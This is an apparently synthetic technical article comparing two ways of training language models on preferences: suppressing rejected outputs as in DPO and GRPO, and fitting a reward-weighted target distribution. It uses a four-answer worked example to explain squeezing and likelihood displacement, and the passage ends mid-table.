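# Training language models on preferences: lowering the probability of rejected outputs versus fitting a reward-based target distribution

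## Preference feedback and the two ways to train on it

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of its outputs are better. It follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. The judgements may come from people, another model or an automatic check. Comparisons are popular partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, relative judgements of two answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

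Developers train models on such judgements in two broad ways. One lowers the probability of the outputs judged worse, usually while raising the probability of the better ones. The other uses rewards to calculate a target probability for every output, then fits the model to that distribution. Both can start from the same formula, so the distinction between them is not always sharp.

### Policies, rewards and preference pairs

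A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output for the given prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over complete outputs, and they write π(y) for the probability of output y. The probability of a long text is a product of hundreds of numbers below one, so training uses logarithms. The log-probability of an output rises towards zero as the output becomes certain. A probability of 0.60 has a log-probability of about −0.5, and a probability of 0.05 has a log-probability of about −3.0.

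Training also needs a reference model, π_ref, for comparison. This is a frozen copy of the model taken at the start of training, normally after supervised fine-tuning.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that assigns each output a score r(y). The Bradley–Terry model is usually used to relate scores to choices. It gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward gap of 1 gives about 73%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change it. The labels are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley,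 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two earlier studies.

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output. In mathematics it can compare the final answer with the correct one, and in coding it can run unit tests. The check gives a verifiable reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

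Consider one prompt with only four possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 |

The model gives answer A most often, but A gets zero reward. B is the best answer, C has some merit, and D is bad and the model rarely gives it. Annotators have labelled only one pair, preferring B to D, and have not compared A with any other answer.

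### The objective and its optimum

An obvious goal is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the policy's outputs. In the example, this leads to a policy that answers B every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and argue that the objective itself causes it. It would happen even with a perfect reward function and unlimited exploration, because any probability left on a lower-reward output reduces the average. They grant that there is a case for caring only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor. Maximising expected reward also calls for caution when the reward comes from a learned model because, as Rafailov and colleagues mention, the model's scores are accurate only for outputs similar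 to those it learned from.

The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(y)] is the expected reward under the policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

with the sum running over all outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The temperature β sets the price of departing from the reference.

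A little algebra gives the best possible policy. Writing both terms of J as one sum and dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

Σ π(y) · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β] = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), repairs that and defines the target distribution:

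π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting it back gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is best when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and any other policy falls short by exactly β times its divergence from π*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimum using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one. Fan also observes that the objective is the same for human preferences and verifiable rewards, except for the source of r.

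For the four answers, the target looks like this at three temperatures:

| Answer | Reference | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.997 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.018 | below 0.0001 |

Smaller values of β tilt the target more strongly towards reward, and at β = 0.1 nearly all the probability is on B. A and D have the same reward, so A remains twelve times as probable as D at every value of β. The target rescales the reference model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

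At β = 0.5, C's target probability is slightly lower than its starting probability, even though its reward of 0.5 is well above the reference model's average of 0.30. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 0.51 at this temperature. This threshold is higher than the average reward because B's much larger exponential makes up most of Z.

### From the same optimum to DPO

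Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the preferred output and lowers the rejected one, which makes it a natural representative of the first way of training. Its derivation nevertheless begins with π*. Taking logarithms in the formula for the target and solving for the reward gives

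r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for real text, since it sums over every possible output. But β log Z is the same for all outputs to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The troublesome term cancels. With y_w for the preferred output and y_l for the rejected one, the probability of the recorded choice is

σ(β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

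Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy π in the place of π* and look for the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

The quantity r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) serves as an implicit reward, which one can read off from the policy and the reference model. A training step on the pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

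β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)]

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the log-probability of y increases fastest. The minus sign in the bracket is the suppression of the rejected output. The factor in front is close to β when the implicit rewards order the pair wrongly, and it shrinks towards zero once they order it correctly by a wide margin.

In the example, the policy starts out equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and σ(0) is one half. With β = 0.5, the first step has a coefficient of +0.25 on B and −0.25 on D. The loss does not contain A or C. At the target, the implicit rewards of B and D differ by exactly 1, their true reward gap, and B is about 37 times as probable as D, up from five times at the start. But many other distributions have the same ratio, including some in which A keeps most of the probability and B is less probable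 than it was at the start.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) restates the earlier result that, if the preference dataset is large enough for its pairs to cover all possible outputs, training on preferences amounts to matching the distribution that the rewards induce to the one behind the labels. DPO is then a form of distribution fitting. One pair among four answers does not meet this condition, and a real collection of texts meets it only if we assume that the model generalises well from the pairs it has seen.

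### Two distances to the target

The KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far a policy is from the target. The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the policy's outputs and is large when the policy often produces outputs that are unlikely under the target. The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's outputs and is large when the policy rarely produces outputs that have substantial probability under the target.

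Two imperfect policies show the difference between forward and reverse KL when the target has β = 0.5. Suppose the first gives B a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. It almost never produces A or C, and its forward KL is 0.65 and its reverse KL 0.30. Suppose the second keeps a reasonable spread over A, B and C (0.15, 0.45 and 0.10) but gives the worthless D a probability of 0.30. Its forward KL is 0.29 and its reverse KL 0.61. The second policy is therefore closer to the target under forward KL but farther from it under reverse KL.

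The reverse KL appeared in the derivation of the optimum. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove the general result that maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GIST*, use both the forward and the reverse KL for verifiable rewards. They associate the forward KL with correct outputs that the policy produces too rarely, and the reverse KL with incorrect outputs that it produces too often.

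Minimising the forward KL appears to require samples from π*, which nobody has. One can instead draw outputs from the reference model and correct for the mismatch with a weight, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *RLHF in an SFT Way*. Up to a constant,

KL(π* ‖ π) = −E[(exp(r(y)/β)/Z) · log π(y)], with y drawn from π_ref

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that each output's loss is multiplied by a nonnegative weight, which is larger for high-reward outputs. Constructing a target also involves the practical work of estimating Z and choosing which outputs to store.

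A policy flexible enough to reproduce π* exactly would bring both distances to zero. The choice between them matters because real training doesn't reach an exact match, and the two directions penalize errors differently.

### Advantages in group-based methods

Many training runs, especially those with verifiable rewards, work neither from stored pairs nor from a fixed set of weighted outputs. They sample several fresh outputs for each prompt and compare them with one another. The best-known form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. If a group contains G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

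A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token of the output receives the same advantage. A positive value raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it, within a limit on how much a single update can change each token's probability.

Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a value model, a separate network usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves much memory and computation but requires more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The original method also subtracts a KL penalty towards the reference model directly in its training objective, with a coefficient of 0.04 in that experiment.

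*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for prompts whose outputs are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect, because the standard deviation of their rewards is small. With 0/1 rewards, a lone correct answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. When all rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is only one component of GRPO, and *OR Else* (2026) keeps it but replaces the loss.

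Suppose the policy in the example produces a group of twenty answers in exact proportion to the reference probabilities, giving twelve As, five Bs, two Cs and one D. The mean reward is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.43. B gets an advantage of +1.63, C gets +0.46, and A and D get −0.70 each. Unlike the labelled pair, the group includes the habitual answer A.

### Suppression and target matching compared

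Training a model directly to make something less likely predates preference data. To stop language models from repeating themselves, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) added a loss term that penalises the probability of chosen "negative candidates", such as words already in the text. Target matching comes from older work in reinforcement learning. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) connected reward maximisation with a statistical fitting procedure, and *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) built on this framework for robots. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) bounded the KL divergence from observed data and obtained a new policy equal to the old one times an exponential, the same form as π*. For language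 models, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) explicitly separated the two steps, first computing the target and then training a model to approximate it. The target may include requirements on the whole distribution, for instance that half of all texts mention a female character.

A common notation helps to compare the two approaches. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO as the same kind of update, in which each output's ∇ log π(y) has some coefficient in front of it. The methods differ in where the outputs come from and in how they compute the coefficient. These are the coefficients for the first step of the example, at β = 0.5:

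| Answer | DPO on the pair B, D | GRPO advantage, group of twenty | Forward-KL weight, exp(r/β)/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | −0.70 | 0.36 |
| B | +0.25 | +1.63 | 2.67 |
| C | none | +0.46 | 0.98 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.70 | 0.36 |

The columns are on different scales, so only the pattern within each is informative. Suppression means a negative coefficient, and both DPO and GRPO have them. Du and colleagues object to negative coefficients because, in a plain weighted loss, they let an output's log-probability fall indefinitely, which leaves the loss without a lower bound. In the last column every coefficient is positive, even for the worthless answers. A and D still lose probability because the probabilities must add up to one and B's coefficient is much larger.

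The signs in this table do not quite distinguish the two approaches. Over samples from the policy itself, the average of ∇ log π(y) is zero, so subtracting a constant from every coefficient can change the signs but leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting 1 from the forward-KL weights gives −0.64 for A, +1.67 for B, −0.02 for C and −0.64 for D. These values resemble the GRPO advantages except for C, which has half the reward but gets much less than half the credit because the weights grow exponentially with reward. Korbak and colleagues make essentially this subtraction in their distribution-matching method, which therefore pushes some outputs down even though it fits an explicit target. They use it to reduce the noise in the updates, and report more stable training that needs fewer samples.

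Target matching gives each answer a target probability, which for D is 0.018 at β = 0.5. An update that fits the target stops lowering D's probability, on average, once the whole policy matches the target distribution. The preference label records only that D is worse than B, so it doesn't specify how far to lower D's probability or which answer should receive the probability D loses.

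## What happens when an output is pushed down

The softmax function, the last step of a language model, turns a set of scores into probabilities. When D loses probability, this function affects which answers gain it.

### One push on four answers

Before each token, the network computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit. The softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

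For simplicity, we can treat the four answers as four tokens in a single softmax. Raising one token's logit increases the denominator, which lowers the probability of the other three.

Suppose a training step lowers log p_D and does nothing else. The derivative of log p_D is 1 − p_D with respect to D's own logit and −p_k with respect to the logit of any other answer k. A step of size η against this gradient therefore changes the logits as follows:

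- D's logit falls by η(1 − p_D)
- every other logit rises by η · p_k

With η = 1, D's logit falls by 0.95, while A's rises by 0.60, B's by 0.25 and C's by 0.10. A, which was already the most probable answer, rises the most. The table shows the probabilities after this push, after three pushes on D, and after a single push on A instead.

| Answer | Reward | Start | One push on D | Three pushes on D | One push on A |
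|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.06 |
| Average reward | | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The first push acts only on D, but B and C also lose probability. A's probability rises by 0.108, with 0.037 coming from D and 0.071 from B and C. The push makes the worthless answer D rarer, but the average reward falls because A, the model's usual answer, is also worthless. After three pushes, the model answers A nine times out of ten.

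B's logit rises and its probability still falls, because what counts is how its rise compares with the average. The appendix to *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard approximation for small steps:

Δp_i = p_i · (Δz_i − Σ p_j · Δz_j)

An answer gains only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change. Putting in the logit changes from a push on D gives a simple condition. Another answer k gains if

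p_k > Σ p_j² − p_D

The sum of the squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same answer, so it is high when the distribution is concentrated. Here the sum is 0.435 and the threshold is 0.385, and only A's probability is above the threshold. If A is pushed down instead, the threshold is 0.435 − 0.60, which is negative, so all the other answers gain probability.

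### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this movement of probability the squeezing effect. They analysed a softmax classifier with fixed input features, in which only the last layer learns. They proved that pushing down one label always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other label.

How the remaining labels change depends on the distribution. Ren and Sutherland describe three tendencies, which they don't claim as guarantees. Likely labels tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. The more peaked the distribution, the more labels lose probability, until only the top one gains. The effect is worse when the label being pushed down was already improbable. The threshold above follows the same pattern, because a peaked distribution has a large sum of squared probabilities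 and an improbable label subtracts little from it.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives an intuitive reason why pushing down an output also raises the top logit. A softmax probability falls when its own logit falls or when the denominator grows. The exponential function is steepest where the logit is highest, so raising the top logit enlarges the denominator fastest. Gradient descent follows the steepest direction, which lowers the output's own logit and enlarges the denominator at the same time.

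Ren and Sutherland illustrated the tendencies with a 50-class model. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most probable, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of roughly 0.00001, greatly raised class 11 and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. Class 42 had almost no probability to lose, so class 11's gain came from the plausible alternatives. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, and a language model typically has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens.

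In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with three classes. They first trained a model on class 0 for ten epochs (passes through the data) to imitate supervised fine-tuning. They then lowered the probability of class 1. Class 2 also lost probability, although the second stage never used it, and only class 0 gained.

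DPO, however, also raises the preferred output, with the same coefficient. If both pushes act on the same softmax, their side effects cancel. With η = 1, B's logit rises by exactly 1, D's falls by exactly 1, and the logits of A and C don't move. B's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.49, and A's drops to 0.43. So on answers one token long, DPO would not squeeze probability towards A.

Longer texts are different because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Two answers to the same prompt may share their first few words, but once they diverge, their preceding text differs, so the upward and downward pushes act on different softmaxes. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, and leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. Their proof covers only the downward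 push at a single position, and only experiments can show how much squeezing occurs in a full DPO run.

### From a single softmax to a language model

All the outputs of a language model depend on the same parameters, so a step on one text also changes the probabilities of others. Ren and Sutherland express this by splitting the effect of a small step into three factors. For a training text u and some other text o that one wants to observe,

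Δ log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. In supervised fine-tuning, G is the model's predicted distribution minus the correct token, so it shrinks as the model learns the text. DPO has one such term for each output in the pair, with opposite signs, and both are multiplied by the factor that shrinks as the gap between implicit rewards widens. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities must add up to one. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two texts are to the model by multiplying the gradients of their logits. For example, training an image classifier on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because K is large for similar shapes. The analysis assumes that the relative sizes of these similarities stay fairly stable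 during training.

To test the account, they trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two widely used datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the two recorded outputs, paraphrases of each, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and scrambled words.

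Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs raised their average log-probability from about −130 to −90. Paraphrases and even the rejected outputs became more likely at first, because they resemble the training text, then less likely as the similarity effect weakened and the preferred output took up more of the total probability. Scrambled words became less likely from the start. Preferred answers to *other* training prompts kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one cause of hallucination, since the model becomes more likely to answer one question with material from another.

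Under DPO, the gap between preferred and rejected outputs widened throughout training, as intended, but every kind of text measured became less probable, including the preferred output. The rejected output's probability fell faster than that of its paraphrases, and the preferred output's fell more slowly than that of its paraphrases, so the upward and downward pushes both acted in the expected directions. With the same learning rate in both stages, most texts also lost probability much faster under DPO than during supervised fine-tuning.

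To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred output. The total for these top tokens rose from −113 to −63, a bigger gain than supervised fine-tuning had given the preferred outputs. This is good evidence that the predictions became more peaked, but weaker evidence about quality, because the top tokens at successive positions don't form a text that the model would write. Ren and Sutherland propose that the peakedness explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

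*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the same pattern on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of the rejected outputs fell by 26.35 and that of the preferred outputs by 11.90, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85. A drop of 11.90 makes a whole output about 150,000 times less probable. This change still lowers DPO's loss, because the gap between preferred and rejected outputs grew by 14.45.

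These measurements fit the squeezing account, but shared parameters can also lower the preferred output directly when the two outputs resemble each other. An intervention helps to separate the explanations. If the harm comes from pushing on improbable outputs, making the rejected outputs more probable beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected outputs of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, followed by ordinary DPO. The other texts then fell more slowly and the top tokens gained less. They also had two language models compare answers to about 1,000 test prompts with those from the usual procedure:

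| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the modified model was slightly worse, as expected after training it to imitate bad answers. After DPO it was better, though by one judge's count the advantage was small at two of the three checkpoints. Mouiche and Bahi tried the same preparation on their smaller model. Unrelated outputs lost 20.27 units instead of 27.55, but preferred outputs lost 12.20, slightly more than without the preparation. The rejected output's starting probability therefore affects how much unrelated outputs lose, but it doesn't fully explain the preferred output's decline.

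### Why the model's own samples suffer less

Preference datasets often contain answers written by people or by other models. Training on such a fixed collection is called off-policy. The current model may assign low probability to both answers in a pair, and the rejected one is then like class 42. In on-policy training, the model generates the outputs itself, so they more often have substantial probability.

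The example shows two advantages of this. First, pushing down the likely answer A raised B from 0.25 to 0.36. Second, unlikely answers are pushed down less often. If the model generates the answers to be pushed down, D comes up once in twenty samples, and less often as its probability falls. On average, the update on D is then p_D times as strong as a push applied at every step, which equals the gradient of the probability itself, since p · ∇ log p = ∇p.

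*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this gradient and finds that each alternative token's logit rises in proportion to p_error · p_k, where p_error is the probability of the wrong token and p_k is the probability of the alternative. The paper concludes that negative feedback leads to an irreversible collapse onto the dominant path. The factor p_k does favour alternatives that are already likely, but the factor p_error shrinks the update as the wrong token becomes less likely. If the dominant path is itself wrong, it also receives most of the downward pushes.

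*BAPO* (2025) derives a similar distinction for individual tokens. Pushing down improbable tokens sharpens the distribution, while pushing down probable ones flattens it and so raises its entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread. Experiments with verifiable rewards partly support this. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training only on a model's incorrect samples kept entropy higher, while training only on correct ones reduced it rapidly.

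Sampling from the model does not fully protect against this, though. A long output that is typical as a whole still contains some low-probability tokens, and a negative coefficient pushes those down as well. Ren and Sutherland cite earlier machine translation experiments in which centring the rewards around zero, which creates negative coefficients, made the output distribution more peaked than using rewards between 0 and 1. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that on-policy training with negative gradients behaved much like its off-policy counterpart. Its explanation is that training concentrates on problems the model often solves, which interferes with those it rarely solves. A calculation for a single softmax can't capture this interference between problems.

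Pushing outputs down also causes difficulty when nearly every sample is wrong. *R³L* (2026) considers groups in which likely answers fail and the model hardly ever samples the correct one. Lowering the probability of the failures frees a large amount of probability, but nothing directs it towards the right answer. In the example, pushing A down also raised the worthless D from 0.05 to 0.06. The paper attributes stagnating rewards and a loss of structured behaviour to this process.

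### Does a negative weight make training unstable?

Du and colleagues object to negative coefficients because they leave the loss with no lower limit. With a weight of −1, the weighted loss −w · log p becomes log p, which is −3.0 at a probability of 0.05, −13.8 at one in a million, and falls without limit as p approaches zero. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem and adds that the derivative with respect to p has size 1/p, which is 20 at a probability of 0.05 and a million at one in a million. It concludes that gradients become more unstable as the model suppresses an output further, eventually causing numerical overflow and erasing what the model learned from good examples. *BAPO* likewise warns that improbable tokens with negative coefficients may cause gradients to explode.

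The statement about the loss is correct, but the one about the gradient is misleading. Training doesn't adjust p directly. It adjusts parameters, which determine the logits, and the softmax converts these into p. The derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), and by the chain rule

(1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The factor 1/p cancels, as it does in Ren and Sutherland's derivation for the supervised loss. At a probability of one in a million, the gradient on the pushed logit is 0.999999, only slightly more than the 0.95 at the start of the example. The gradient on the parameters also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the logits and on how many tokens the output has, but it contains no factor that grows as 1/p.

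The problem with the plain negative weight is that the push doesn't fade as the output becomes less likely. The gradient on an output's logit has size 1 − p whether training raises or lowers the output. Raising the output shrinks the gradient towards zero, so the updates become negligible, but lowering it brings the gradient closer to its maximum. In the example, D's log-probability goes from −3.0 to −4.4, −5.9 and −7.6 over three pushes, and the drop per push approaches 2. The decline never stops, and every further push moves more probability to A. Luo and colleagues reach a related conclusion by tracking the model's prediction errors through training. Ordinary steps shrink the errors, while negative steps enlarge them, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most.

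The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues, −log(1 − p), instead pushes less hard as an output becomes rarer. It reaches its minimum of zero when the output is impossible, and its gradient on the pushed logit is p, so D would receive a push of 0.05 instead of 0.95. But Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negative Self-Distillation* that this loss grows without limit as p approaches one, and that its strongest updates fall on tokens the model is confident about, such as punctuation. Lowering an output's probability therefore doesn't require an unbounded decline, although each formula pushes too hard over some range of p.

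Du and colleagues name DPO among the methods whose negative weights lead to an unbounded loss. But DPO's loss is −log σ(m), where m is the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards, and this can never fall below zero. Du and colleagues prove the same lower bound for losses with only positive weights. With β = 0.5, the coefficient on both outputs, β · σ(−m), falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.003 at a gap of 5.

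Even so, DPO's loss reaches zero only at an infinite implicit reward gap. At the target distribution for β = 0.5, the gap between B and D is 1 and the coefficient is still 0.13, more than half its initial value, so training on the pair continues past the target. A small β lets the log-probabilities move far apart, because an implicit reward gap of m corresponds to a log-probability gap of m/β. With β = 0.1, the coefficient falls to about 1% of its initial value only when the implicit reward gap reaches 5, which is a log-probability gap of 50. The loss also restricts only the difference between the two log-probabilities, so both can fall together.

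Repeated labels would give DPO a finite stopping point. If many judges compared B and D and followed the Bradley–Terry model, about 73% would choose B and 27% would choose D, and the opposing updates would balance at a gap of exactly 1. When the data contain only one label for each pair, as in the example, there are no opposing updates.

Du and colleagues are therefore right that a plain negative weight on log p gives a loss with no lower bound. Their objection applies to DPO only in that DPO has no stopping point.

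## When the preferred output becomes less likely too

In the Pythia run described above, DPO made the preferred outputs about 150,000 times less probable while raising their probability relative to the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as occurring when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred outputs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which uses the term "probability displacement", cites eleven papers on it.

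The lost probability has to go to other outputs. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those outputs are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. In the example, losing probability to a rewording of B would be benign, while losing it to A, which has zero reward, would be catastrophic.

### What the loss allows and what free logits rule out

If a model could set every logit independently, a DPO step on a pair could not cause displacement. For outputs one token long, the step moves only the pair's two logits, as in the earlier example with B and D. If the preferred logit rises by s and the rejected one falls by s, the preferred output's log-probability changes, to first order, by

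Δ log p_w ≈ s · (1 − p_w + p_l)

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected output. Since p_w is at most 1, the change is never negative. For B and D the factor is 1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.80.

The same holds for longer outputs if each context has its own free logits. The two pushes cancel over any opening words the outputs share. The formula applies at the first word where they differ, and after that only the upward push acts on the preferred output. Displacement can therefore occur only if the outputs share parameters.

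The DPO loss restricts only the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it does not prevent both from falling. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a version for whole distributions. If a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy made from it by multiplying the probabilities of all the outputs in the data by the same factor below 1 and giving the remainder to outputs outside the data. In the example, B at 0.667 and D at 0.018 have the same loss as B at 0.0667 and D at 0.0018, although the second policy gives A and C a combined 93%.

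Guo and colleagues suggest that ordinary forgetting causes part of the drop in the preferred output's probability. Supervised fine-tuning makes both the preferred and rejected outputs far more probable than meaningless text, but DPO doesn't preserve this difference. Once the gap between the two outputs is wide, the update is close to zero and no longer raises either probability when it falls.

### Displacement with one prompt and one token

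Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to training with many examples or long outputs, or to the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a setting with almost none of these factors. Each prompt, taken from the Persona dataset, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest average fall in the preferred token's probability during training.

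| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Opposed or different tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of "no" | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no" | yes, Yeah |
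| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, but language models treat them as separate tokens. The largest fall in the table, in Llama's probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, was therefore benign. The harmful cases arose when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" often made it much more likely to say "Yes". Razin and colleagues found similar results without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, another loss based on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

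### How a push away from "Never" can favour "Yes"

Explaining these results requires the step before the softmax, where the network computes a logit for each token. The network turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) h, called the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector W_z, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product W_z · h, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

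A DPO step on a one-token pair moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, towards the preferred token's unembedding and away from the rejected one's. This changes every token's logit by an amount proportional to W_z · (W_w − W_l). Suppose that the vectors have two entries, one for agreement and one for whatever else sets "Never" apart, and that the step moves h by exactly W_w − W_l = (0.5, −1):

| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
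|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 1) | 0.10 | −1.75 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | 0.40 | +0.50 | 0.67 |

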